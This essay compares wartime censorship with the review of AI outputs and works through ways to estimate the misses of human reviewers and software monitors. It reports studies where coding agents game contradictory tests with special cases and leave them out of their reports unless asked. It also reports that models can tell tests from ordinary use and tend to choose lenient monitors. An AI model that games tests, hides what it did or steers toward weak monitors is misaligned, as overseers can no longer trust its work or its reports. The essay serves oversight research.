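Official accounts tend to give a general judgment rather than figures. *M. I. 10*, a US Army history of its censorship section in the First World War, calls the censorship of messages crossing the Mexican border "never very effective" because it left so many points uncovered. In September 1918 the President allowed new stations at the places where people were evading it. The history reports a large improvement but gives no figures for before or after.

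A miss rate for the censors may exist somewhere, but nearly all the intelligence and security files of the US Office of Censorship are under seal, and nobody may read them without the President's permission, according to the National Archives' guide to its records. The study of agents' letters that Pierce mentioned covered only those that censors had caught. Most known misses came to light by accident, as with the doll letters that Argentina sent back, or because the people who fooled the censors talked about it later, as British prisoners of war did.

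Postwar American manuals suggest that supervisors also judged examiners mainly by their catches. The U.S. Army's *Armed Forces Censorship* (1955), a field manual on soldiers' mail, directed the chief postal censor to judge examiners' efficiency from the reports they wrote on suspicious letters. An examiner who missed a great deal would write few reports, but so would a careful one whose letters happened to be harmless. But the manual also required supervisors to re-examine some of the examiners' work.

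### Re-reading the officers' work

The American army in France could have calculated a miss rate from its re-censoring. The Base Censor's staff read soldiers' letters that platoon officers had already passed. They also read the officers' own letters, which normally went out on the officer's signature alone, to see how conscientiously the officers had censored themselves.

Captain Adams concluded in *Operations of Base Censor's Office* that most units had censored their mail well. His office recorded how many letters it re-read. If he had also reported how many of those broke the rules, readers could have calculated how often the units' officers missed violations.

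Some officers tried to avoid censoring letters altogether by having their men send all their mail in the Blue Envelopes meant for private letters, which went straight to the Base Censor. Adams found this very hard to prove. He thought his staff had caught enough flagrant cases to deter others, but admitted that many more had undoubtedly got away with it.

British officers dodged the duty too. Spartacus Educational's *Letters from the Trenches* quotes the memoirs of John Reith, later the first head of the BBC, who put his platoon on their honour and gave the censor's stamp to his sergeant. Another officer, Guy Chapman, remembered reading his men's letters "casually, hurriedly". In the Second World War, according to PBS, the American army still considered censoring letters an unimportant job and often gave it to someone like the chaplain.

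On paper, an officer had censored every letter from Reith's platoon. A re-reader could have discovered otherwise only by finding forbidden information in the letters, and might have had to read many of them. Suppose 2 percent of soldiers' letters break the rules, and a careful officer catches 80 percent of those. A re-reader who checks 50 letters passed by each officer can expect to find one violation if the officer reads nothing and 0.2 if he is careful. He will find no violations in the idle officer's letters about 36 percent of the time. With 500 letters from each, he can expect ten violations from the idle officer's batch and two from the careful officer's, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

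Adams wrote that unit censorship could succeed only if specially trained people supervised it thoroughly. But his Paris office did the least re-censoring in the summer of 1918, when the officers' error rate was probably at its highest because new units were arriving faster than anyone could instruct their officers.

To prevent this, the 1955 manual required the area censor to keep a duty roster of units and call in each one's mail periodically, on dates the unit did not know. A roster shows when an overworked staff has skipped a check, though it doesn't give them more time to do the checks.

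### Test censorship in 1945

After the war in Europe ended, Britain's War Office stopped officers from censoring their own men's letters but kept a second reading, a "test censorship" at the base, for military security, according to Hansard (1945). This was still necessary that October, according to an answer in Hansard. By December, the War Secretary was giving a different purpose in Hansard, which was to keep local civilians from using the army's post to get around civil censorship. He had no figures to hand for how many men the test censorship employed. In Burma, the army made only occasional checks, according to Hansard's *Letters censorship*.

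Once the officers had stopped reading the mail, test censorship could no longer measure their judgment and could only sample what the mail contained. Similarly, if an AI company stops asking users to approve an agent's actions but still audits a sample of them, the audit can show how often the agent does something harmful, but not whether users would have stopped it.

### Two independent readers

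A company can estimate what its reviewers miss by having two of them read the same outputs without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose the first finds 40 bad outputs, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 20 of the first one's 40, which suggests a recall of 50 percent. If 30 is half of the bad outputs, there are about 60. In general:

**estimated total = first reader's finds × second reader's finds ÷ finds in common**

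or here, 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Between them the reviewers found 50 different bad outputs (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten got past both. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Even when the method works, numbers this small leave a wide margin of error. The true total could plausibly be between 50 and about 70, so the two reviewers may have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

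The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose there are actually 100 bad outputs, half easy to recognise and half hard, and each reviewer catches 80 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
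| Missed by both | 2 | 40.5 | 42.5 |

The formula gives a total of 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62. The reviewers would believe they had missed about five bad outputs between them, when they had really missed more than 42. If neither reviewer could recognise any of the hard ones, those outputs would not affect the figures at all.

Qualified people do miss the same errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer filed a document citing court decisions that didn't exist. The trial court missed the false citations too and relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out. Reviewers at leading conferences have also missed made-up references in papers. A false citation looks just like a real one, so a second reviewer who doesn't look it up adds very little protection.

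The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer is good at finding security flaws and the other at finding factual errors, their lists will barely overlap and the formula will greatly overestimate how many problems both missed. False alarms have the same effect, so someone should confirm each find before counting it.

Some evaluators already collect the right kind of data. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts each graded all 280 runs of an AI research system without knowing which version had produced each one. Their agreement averaged 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but it doesn't measure how many defects all three missed. If each expert had listed the defects they found, the overlaps between the lists would give at least a low estimate of that number.

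Double reading need not add much work, because a company can do it on a sample. Giving a tenth of the outputs to a second reviewer adds only a tenth to the reading.

### Planting known errors

Seeded tests can directly measure recall, the share of bad outputs that reviewers catch. Suppose a company plants 50 bad outputs among the real ones over a month and its reviewers catch 30, a recall of 60 percent. In the same month, they also catch 12 real bad outputs. If they catch real and planted ones at the same rate, they saw about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real bad outputs and missed eight. With only 50 planted items, their recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 percent, so they may have missed between about five and 14.

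Censorship planners came close to this method. The 1965 manual by the Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force called for staff to send "controlled" letters through the examining sections at irregular intervals to check whether mail was being delayed. If some of those letters had mentioned a troop movement, the same procedure would also have measured misses.

Airports use it routinely. In the best-known tests, which ABC News reported in June 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Even allowing for the small number of tests, screeners were probably catching no more than about 12 percent of such attempts. The investigators knew how checkpoints worked, so ordinary smugglers may have been easier to catch. ABC reported a failure rate of around 80 percent from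 another round of tests in 2017.

Many X-ray machines also run a simpler test. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether he spotted it. This can test each screener hundreds of times, but only on reading images. It could not have revealed the weakness found in one of the 2015 attempts, when an investigator set off an alarm and screeners patted him down without finding the fake bomb taped to his back.

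AI review has several stages too, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing them together. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way into the program, across all of its agent activity, then measure what share gets past both the AI monitors and the people. Suppose it plants 100 flaws and the monitor flags 85, of which reviewers recognise 51. The monitor's recall is 85 percent, but 49 flaws get through. The monitor missed 15 of these and reviewers cleared the other 34, so the company should probably work on its reviewers first.

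Planting flaws makes bad outputs more common, and people generally catch a larger share of bad items when there are more of them. In the earlier example, 50 planted items raised the number of bad outputs that month from about 20 to about 70, so the reviewers' recall in a normal month may be below 60 percent. Planting fewer items over a longer period would reduce this effect. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted flaws and remove any that the reviewers miss, or they could end up in the product.

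### Which AI reviewers have faced such tests

According to *Handoff*, no company has publicly shared a test like this of the people who handle what its AI monitors flag. The nearest published result is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, which hired testers refused only 13.6 percent of the time. But the testers were standing in for users, and a trained employee who reads a few dozen flagged cases a week might do much better. Deliberate tests set off many of OpenAI's alerts about its own coding agents, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of tests that set off no alert.

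Researchers have tested AI reviewers more thoroughly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems combined caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, though, and combining systems will usually produce more of those too.

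A seeded test can also help explain why reviewers miss errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked short drafts about companies' finances, some of which had one wrong figure. It could look up the original figures only one line at a time. With a single lookup it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught them all. Every error it missed was in a line it hadn't looked up. A company could record which files its human reviewers open during a seeded test. A reviewer who never opened the file with the planted flaw needs more time or a better way of choosing what to open, while one who opened it and saw nothing wrong may need training.

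### Re-reading what reviewers have passed

The third method uses real mistakes instead of planted ones. Lawyers who have used software to sort documents often check a random sample of the discarded ones for any that are relevant, which they call an elusion test. A company can do the same with outputs its reviewers have cleared, checking a random sample for mistakes.

Suppose reviewers read 100,000 outputs in a month and stop 60 bad ones. A more careful reader then checks a random 2,000 of the outputs they passed and finds two bad ones. At that rate, the reviewers missed about 100, so they caught 60 of 160 bad outputs, a recall of 38 percent. Because two is such a small count, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to about 360, which puts recall between 14 and 83 percent. Even if the second reader had found none, the reviewers could still have missed up to 150, by the rule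 of three.

The company can narrow the range by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely, for example among outputs that a monitor flagged and a reviewer then cleared in a few seconds. It has to estimate the misses in each group separately before adding them up. Otherwise the extra samples from the suspicious outputs would make the overall error rate look higher than it is.

This method needs copies, and censors could not re-read a letter once the post office had delivered it. Newspapers are easier to re-read, and one of the few counts of censors' misses comes from them. After Japan surrendered, its regional papers had to send each printed issue to the Allied occupation's censors. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, Chugoku Shimbun and the press code* reports that 71 articles about the atomic bombing in one Hiroshima paper escaped censorship in the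 early period. The center also reports that the occupation authorities added criteria to the censors' guidelines in response to coverage of the bombing, so some of the 71 may have broken no rule in force at the time. An AI company that keeps its logs can also re-read old outputs, but it should judge its reviewers by the rules they were working under.

Checking unflagged cases also makes the system less dependent on its software. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target if the AI caught every detectable error, and 17 did if it caught 60 percent. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the numbers rose to 27 and 25. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they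 fit the idea that a person who reads only flagged items can't catch errors the software misses.

### Failures nobody thought to plant

A seeded test measures recall only for the kinds of failure the testers thought to include. Screeners who catch every planted pistol may still miss an explosive the testers have never heard of.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. If he had planted only false statements, the systems would have caught every one between them. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models in which omissions were more common than invented content (3.45 percent of cases versus 1.47 percent). Yet a tester planting errors will probably think first of adding something false.

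Wartime censors had a similar difficulty. Lieutenant-Colonel C. E. Dansey, a British intelligence officer, warned the Americans in a lecture quoted in *M. I. 10* that a censor needs information from the intelligence service because "he does not know what to look for". Whoever designs a seeded test needs the same kind of help, and people outside the review team may supply some of it.

A second reader who checks passed outputs without a fixed list can find unexpected kinds of failure, but only those the reader can recognise. A user's complaint, a crash or an outside investigation will reveal others. Staff can then plant similar cases to test whether reviewers would catch the next one.

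*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects discovered late. For random samples of AI-produced research work, they would record whether a person had reviewed each piece, what defects turned up afterwards, how serious those were and how long they took to find. Recent work will look better than it is, because its defects have had less time to surface. A company should therefore compare the defects found within a fixed period after each review, say six months, rather than comparing last month's total with last year's.

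## Estimating what human review of AI outputs can catch

The number of bad outputs a review team catches depends on how many outputs there are, how many are bad, how many each reviewer can read, which ones reach a reviewer, and how often the reviewer recognises a bad one. The censors' records give rough values for some of these. But AI systems differ from letter writers in ways that change all of these values, making review easier in some respects and harder in others.

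### What makes AI outputs harder to review than mail

The number of items to review is growing faster than a review team could keep growing. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's models processed seven billion tokens a minute for customers who connected their own software to them (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). That rose to about 22 billion by the second quarter of 2026 (Google, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and nearly 32 billion by the third (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). These figures are measured, but they probably include text that the models read as well as text they wrote. To keep pace with 4.6-fold growth a year, a team of 100 reviewers would need about 460 people after one year and more than 9,000 after three.

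American postal censorship grew even faster in 1942, but it started with almost no staff and only had to catch up with the volume of mail once. That volume could not keep multiplying, because a person had to write each letter, and writing a letter usually takes longer than reading it.

AI has removed that limit. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) quotes the maintainers of a program called Ghostty, who complained that AI agents had eliminated "the natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the code-hosting site GitHub.

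When each reader has more items to review, the share that gets reviewed should fall, and some evidence suggests it does. Treude and Baltes cite data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics. From each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5 percent, and the number merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites another study in which 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. These figures fit the argument in *Flow-by-Flow* that review becomes nominal once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle.

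More encouragingly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects merging every agent-written change without review had fallen steadily. Where projects did skip reviews, they skipped them for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes, so they seem to choose what to review by risk. Treude and Baltes also warn that developers increasingly review code inside their conversations with agents, which leaves no trace on the pull request, so part of the apparent drop in coverage could be a change in where people review.

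Some projects have instead reduced the number of items to review, as the internment camps did with letters. Ghostty now automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for, and GitHub lets projects limit how many an outsider can have open. Projects had adopted restrictions more often than any other response that Treude and Baltes reviewed.

The need for expertise affects both the number of available readers and their recall. Manheim and Homewood point out that more review can make up for a reviewer's ordinary mistakes, but not if reviewers lack the understanding needed to spot a particular failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* would require auditors to be as qualified as experts in the subject and to spend an extended period learning how the company works, whereas American postal censors trained for about a week.

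AI-written work may also take more time per item, though the measured difference is small. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. If every round takes equally long, a reviewer who could handle 100 human-written changes a day could handle about 89 AI-written ones. A fourfold rise in volume would reduce the share of changes that reviewers can check by much more.

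A reviewer has to catch a harmful action in time to prevent the harm. A censor could hold a letter for a day, but an agent can run a command seconds after deciding on it. Requiring the user's approval slows the agent down, but many users stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

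### What makes AI outputs easier to review

A censor had one chance to read a letter before it went back into the post. An AI company can keep every output and search them all later, once it knows what to look for, which increases the share that gets reviewed. Anthropic did this when it scanned 481 million transcripts for cases where models had broken into real systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers tools to search, group and summarise such logs, because logs that nobody can search are of little use for review.

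A company can also run a model again on the same input, so a reviewer who finds one strange answer can estimate how often the model gives that kind of answer to that input. Censors could not have a suspected spy write a letter again and again to see how often dolls came up. If the model gives the strange kind of answer 5 percent of the time, 60 more runs have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one more (1 − 0.95^60).

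In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) used reruns to study cheating by coding agents. He gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 sixty programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest program could pass. Sonnet passed 22 of them anyway by adding a special case to its code for the contradictory test. Ghosh then reran the tasks with one extra sentence in the instructions.

Reruns have limits because an agent may find different files or web pages the second time, and a model may act differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the models represent the difference internally, though that doesn't prove they act on it.

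When many copies of a model share a fault, finding it once is more useful than catching one letter was to a censor. In Ghosh's main study of three Claude models, all 55 cheats worked by adding a special case to the program, so a reviewer who understood one would have known what to look for in the other 54. The company can then act on every copy at once. OpenAI did something like this when it paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. But a faulty update can also raise the base rate in every copy on the same day.

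Software's biggest advantage is that it can read every output, so people's reading time no longer limits how many get a first look. In Ghosh's study, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while a set of fixed rules caught 27. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes (2.5 percent), though it had found a real problem in each. In three of them, a defect in the original benchmark had left a test that contradicted the task's description, and the agent had adapted its code to pass that test. Because the 55 cheats were all fairly plain, the study is good evidence that software can recognise a known kind of fault, but weak evidence about unknown kinds.

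### Whether models behave better when watched

Censorship also affected people whose letters were never stopped. Soldiers knew that someone might read their mail, and many left out what they thought a censor would object to. This reduced how often letters contained forbidden information, but nobody measured by how much. Experiments have so far given conflicting results on whether a model similarly changes its behaviour when someone might review its outputs.

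Ghosh found a large effect. Each row of the table shows the number of cheats on the same sixty tasks.

| Sentence added to the instructions | Cheats |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not add special cases for tests | 1 |

The rate of honest passes on ordinary versions of the tasks did not fall. The plain rule, which didn't mention monitoring, worked at least as well as any of the warnings, so the warnings may have worked mainly by reminding the model what the user wanted rather than through anything like fear of getting caught.

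Ghosh also tested whether cheating would move to unmonitored channels, as enemy mail had moved to ships that avoided Allied ports. He falsely told Sonnet that nobody recorded one of its ways of running commands. None of the four remaining cheats used that method. Four cases are too few to rule out such a shift, especially since *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tended to choose the most lenient monitor when they had a choice.

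Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, got the opposite result with a different kind of rule. They put 1,260 agents, built on seven models, into teams with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks there. Half of the teams also learned that a human auditor would review the chat, and those teams broke the rule about twice as often. The agents may have posted about their broken tests because they saw the auditor as somebody responsible who should know. In earlier work by the same group, telling agents that an auditor would review their file changes had only a weak effect on cheating.

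A third experiment, in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), tested whether models disclose what influences them. Researchers gave models hints with their questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned the hints. It did so 20.7 percent of the time normally and 21.8 percent when the models were told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance.

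Asking the models directly worked much better. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models confirmed seeing the hints 99.4 percent of the time. The question was leading and may have invited a yes, but Ghosh got a similar result with an open one. He asked the models for a final report on what they had changed and why, and the reports disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of 52. So a company might learn more by requesting a report at the end of each agent run than by warning the agent that someone is watching. Reviewers would still need to check some of the reports against the logs, because a model could be less candid about more serious misconduct.

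These differences are large enough to outweigh most choices about staffing. If a system produces ten bad outputs a day and a warning reduces them in the proportion Ghosh measured for an AI reviewer, 3.6 remain. If a warning doubled them, as it doubled forbidden chat posts, there would be twenty. Neither experiment measured the specific bad outputs that a particular company worries about, so a company should test its warning on its own system before relying on it. The comparison below ignores deterrence and assumes ten bad outputs a day.

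### Comparing designs for a million outputs a day

This estimate uses a hypothetical company whose AI system produces a million outputs a day. The next table lists the assumptions about the company, with the nearest measurements for comparison.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a day | 1,000,000 | About 570,000 agent pull requests a day on GitHub in June 2026, from the monthly total in Treude and Baltes |
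| Bad outputs a day | 10 | Seven break-ins found in 481 million Anthropic transcripts, a minimum for one very severe kind |
| Outputs a reader can judge in a day | 100 | None for AI; censors probably managed 25 to 100 letters |
| Reader's recall | 70% | 70% for radiologists in daily screening; 13.6% for hired testers approving commands |
| Software's recall | 90% or 10% | 89% for Anthropic's classifier on planted dangerous commands |
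| Software's false alarm rate | 1% | 2.5% for the AI judge used by Ghosh |

The censors' range of 25 to 100 letters is an estimate from scattered figures. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day has just under five minutes for each. The results below are all calculated from the assumed values, not measured on a real review team.

| Design | Readers | Outputs read a day | Expected catches a day |
|---|---|---|---|
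| Read everything | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 7 |
| Random 1% sample | 100 | 10,000 | 0.07 |
| Triage, software recall 90% | 100 | about 10,000 | 6.3 |
| Triage, software recall 10% | 100 | about 10,000 | 0.7 |
| Triage, software blind to the fault | 100 | about 10,000 | 0 |

Even 10,000 people reading every output miss three of the ten bad ones, because each reader fails to recognise 30 percent of them. With good software, 100 people catch almost as many as the 10,000 would. The other 9,900 readers would catch only 0.7 more a day, so a company that could afford to hire them should probably spend the money on something else, such as better software or repeated readings of the flagged outputs.

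Triage helps even when the software is poor. If a program flags 1 percent of all outputs and catches only 10 percent of the bad ones, bad outputs are still ten times as common in its pile as in a random sample. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a small simulation of AI agents that allocate scarce resources. An auditor with fixed capacity reviewed cases either in order of arrival or by risk. Ordering by risk raised the share of cases reviewed from 65.6 to 91.7 percent and the share of biased decisions caught from 56.2 to 79.2 percent, though the second difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.092). Dividing catches by coverage gives about 86 percent for both orderings, which suggests that the auditor judged cases equally well but saw more of the ones that needed review when they were ordered by risk.

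*Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services, where human oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which readers with a recall of 70 percent catch nothing because the software never sends them a bad output.

Triage can catch fewer faulty outputs than a random sample would. If the program's scores had nothing to do with a particular fault, about 1 percent of the outputs with that fault would reach the review pile by chance, and triage would do as well as a random sample. But if those outputs score as especially safe, always below the threshold, triage catches none of them. A polite, well-organised answer with one wrong dose in it might score that way.

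A hundred readers checking the random sample would find a bad output every 14 days on average, whatever score the program gave it. The wait would vary by chance, exceeding 43 days about one time in twenty.

### How to divide 100 readers

One reader on triage with good software catches as many bad outputs as 90 readers of random samples, so the company would put every reader on triage if it only wanted to maximise its daily catches. Random reading is still worthwhile because the company can act on a catch, for example by repairing a shared fault and training the software to recognise it.

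To see how much random reading is worthwhile, suppose the ten ordinary bad outputs a day continue all year, and the software flags 90 percent of them. There may also be a hidden fault that produces another ten bad outputs a day from 1 January, all of which look safe to the software. The company repairs this fault as soon as a reader catches one example. Each reader moved from triage to random audits gives up 0.063 ordinary catches a day. The average wait for the first example of the hidden fault, in days, is:

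**1 ÷ (hidden bad outputs per day × random coverage × recall)**

Ten readers on random audits, who read 1,000 outputs a day, would take an average of 1 ÷ (10 × 0.001 × 0.7), or about 143 days, to find the fault. The last column of the table allows for the chance that the year ends before anyone finds the fault.

| Readers on random audits | Ordinary catches given up in the year | Average wait to find the hidden fault | Bad outputs prevented in the year, if the fault exists |
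|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never found | 0 |
| 10 | 230 | 143 days | 2,330 |
| 20 | 460 | 71 days | 2,940 |
| 50 | 1,150 | 29 days | 3,360 |
| 100 | 2,300 | 14 days | 3,510 |

Moving the first ten readers from triage to random audits is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about one in ten (230 ÷ 2,330). Moving the next ten would prevent only another 610 bad outputs and lose another 230 catches, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 38 percent. Moving another thirty would be a mistake even if the company knew that the fault existed. So most readers should work on triage and some, perhaps 10 or 20 in 100, on random audits.

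The right number of audit readers depends on what else might reveal the fault. If users would notice it and complain within a month, ten audit readers would prevent only about 30 bad outputs and give up 230 catches. Random audits are therefore most useful for faults that users can't see, such as slightly wrong medical advice, and least useful for faults that crash a program.

How much the company would lose by moving ten readers off triage also depends on the software. If the software's recall on ordinary bad outputs were 10 percent, those ten readers would be catching only 26 a year, so the company would lose very little. It would also lose very little if the software ranked its flagged outputs well, because the remaining readers could skip the least suspicious tenth of the pile, which would contain fewer than a tenth of the bad outputs.

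None of this applies to a single disastrous act. Ten people reading outputs at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of catching it, and if they did, it would probably be too late.

Random audits might also raise triage readers' recall, if the audits include outputs those readers have cleared and the readers know it. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automated advice. The evidence for this deterrent effect on reviewers is older and comes from people.

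### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from triage with 100 readers and good software, and changes one assumption at a time. When readers can't finish the pile, the calculation assumes they take outputs from it at random. All the values are assumed except the 13.6 percent, which was measured.

| Change | Expected catches a day | Share of bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 63% |
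| Ten times the volume, same base rate | 6.3 | 6.3% |
| Ten times as long to read each output | 0.63 | 6.3% |
| Reader's recall of 95% | 8.6 | 86% |
| Reader's recall of 13.6%, as for the hired testers | 1.2 | 12% |
| Software's recall of 10% | 0.7 | 7% |
| One bad output in a million | 0.63 | 63% |
| 100 bad outputs in a million | 63 | 63% |

In the row for higher volume, the number of bad outputs rises from ten a day to 100, but the team still catches about six, so about 94 get through. A manager who counts only catches would see nothing wrong.

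In this arithmetic, the base rate changes the number of bad outputs caught but not the share. In practice, a lower base rate probably reduces the share too, since people tend to miss more when bad items are rare. Random audits would also take much longer to find a fault. If a hidden fault produced one bad output a day instead of ten, 100 people reading randomly chosen outputs would need about 143 days to find it, and ten would need almost four years.

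Because the formula multiplies these quantities, halving coverage, the reader's recall or the software's recall halves the catches. The estimate therefore depends most on the quantities whose assumed values could be furthest off. The reader's recall could plausibly lie anywhere between the testers' 13.6 percent and about 95 percent, a factor of seven. Time per item varies much more. An agent log that needs twelve hours of reading takes about 150 times as long as the five-minute outputs assumed here. If every flagged item were such a log, the 100 readers would finish only 67 a day and catch a bad one about every 24 days.

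The software's recall for a particular fault can range from nearly 100 percent to zero, and more readers, more time or better training can't make up for zero recall. Good software can also make up for most of the other problems. If the program had the same recall but a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the same 100 readers could spend 48 minutes on each flagged output, or handle ten times the volume at the original pace. So the most important number is the share of bad outputs that the software flags while flagging few enough outputs for people to read carefully.

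Little is known about what share of problems review catches. The strongest published evidence from OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had missed, according to IT Brief UK. But employees report only the problems they notice, which are probably the easier ones to catch, so a monitor could flag everything they report and still miss most other problems.

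The estimate goes out of date quickly as volume grows. If volume rose 4.6-fold in a year, as Google's traffic did, and the company kept the same 100 readers and the same software, the share of bad outputs caught would fall from 63 to about 14 percent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. If the load exceeded that maximum, the company would have to add reviewers, slow the system down or pause its less important agents. It could also raise the threshold so that fewer outputs go to reviewers, but it should first use a seeded test to measure how many bad outputs the higher threshold would let through.
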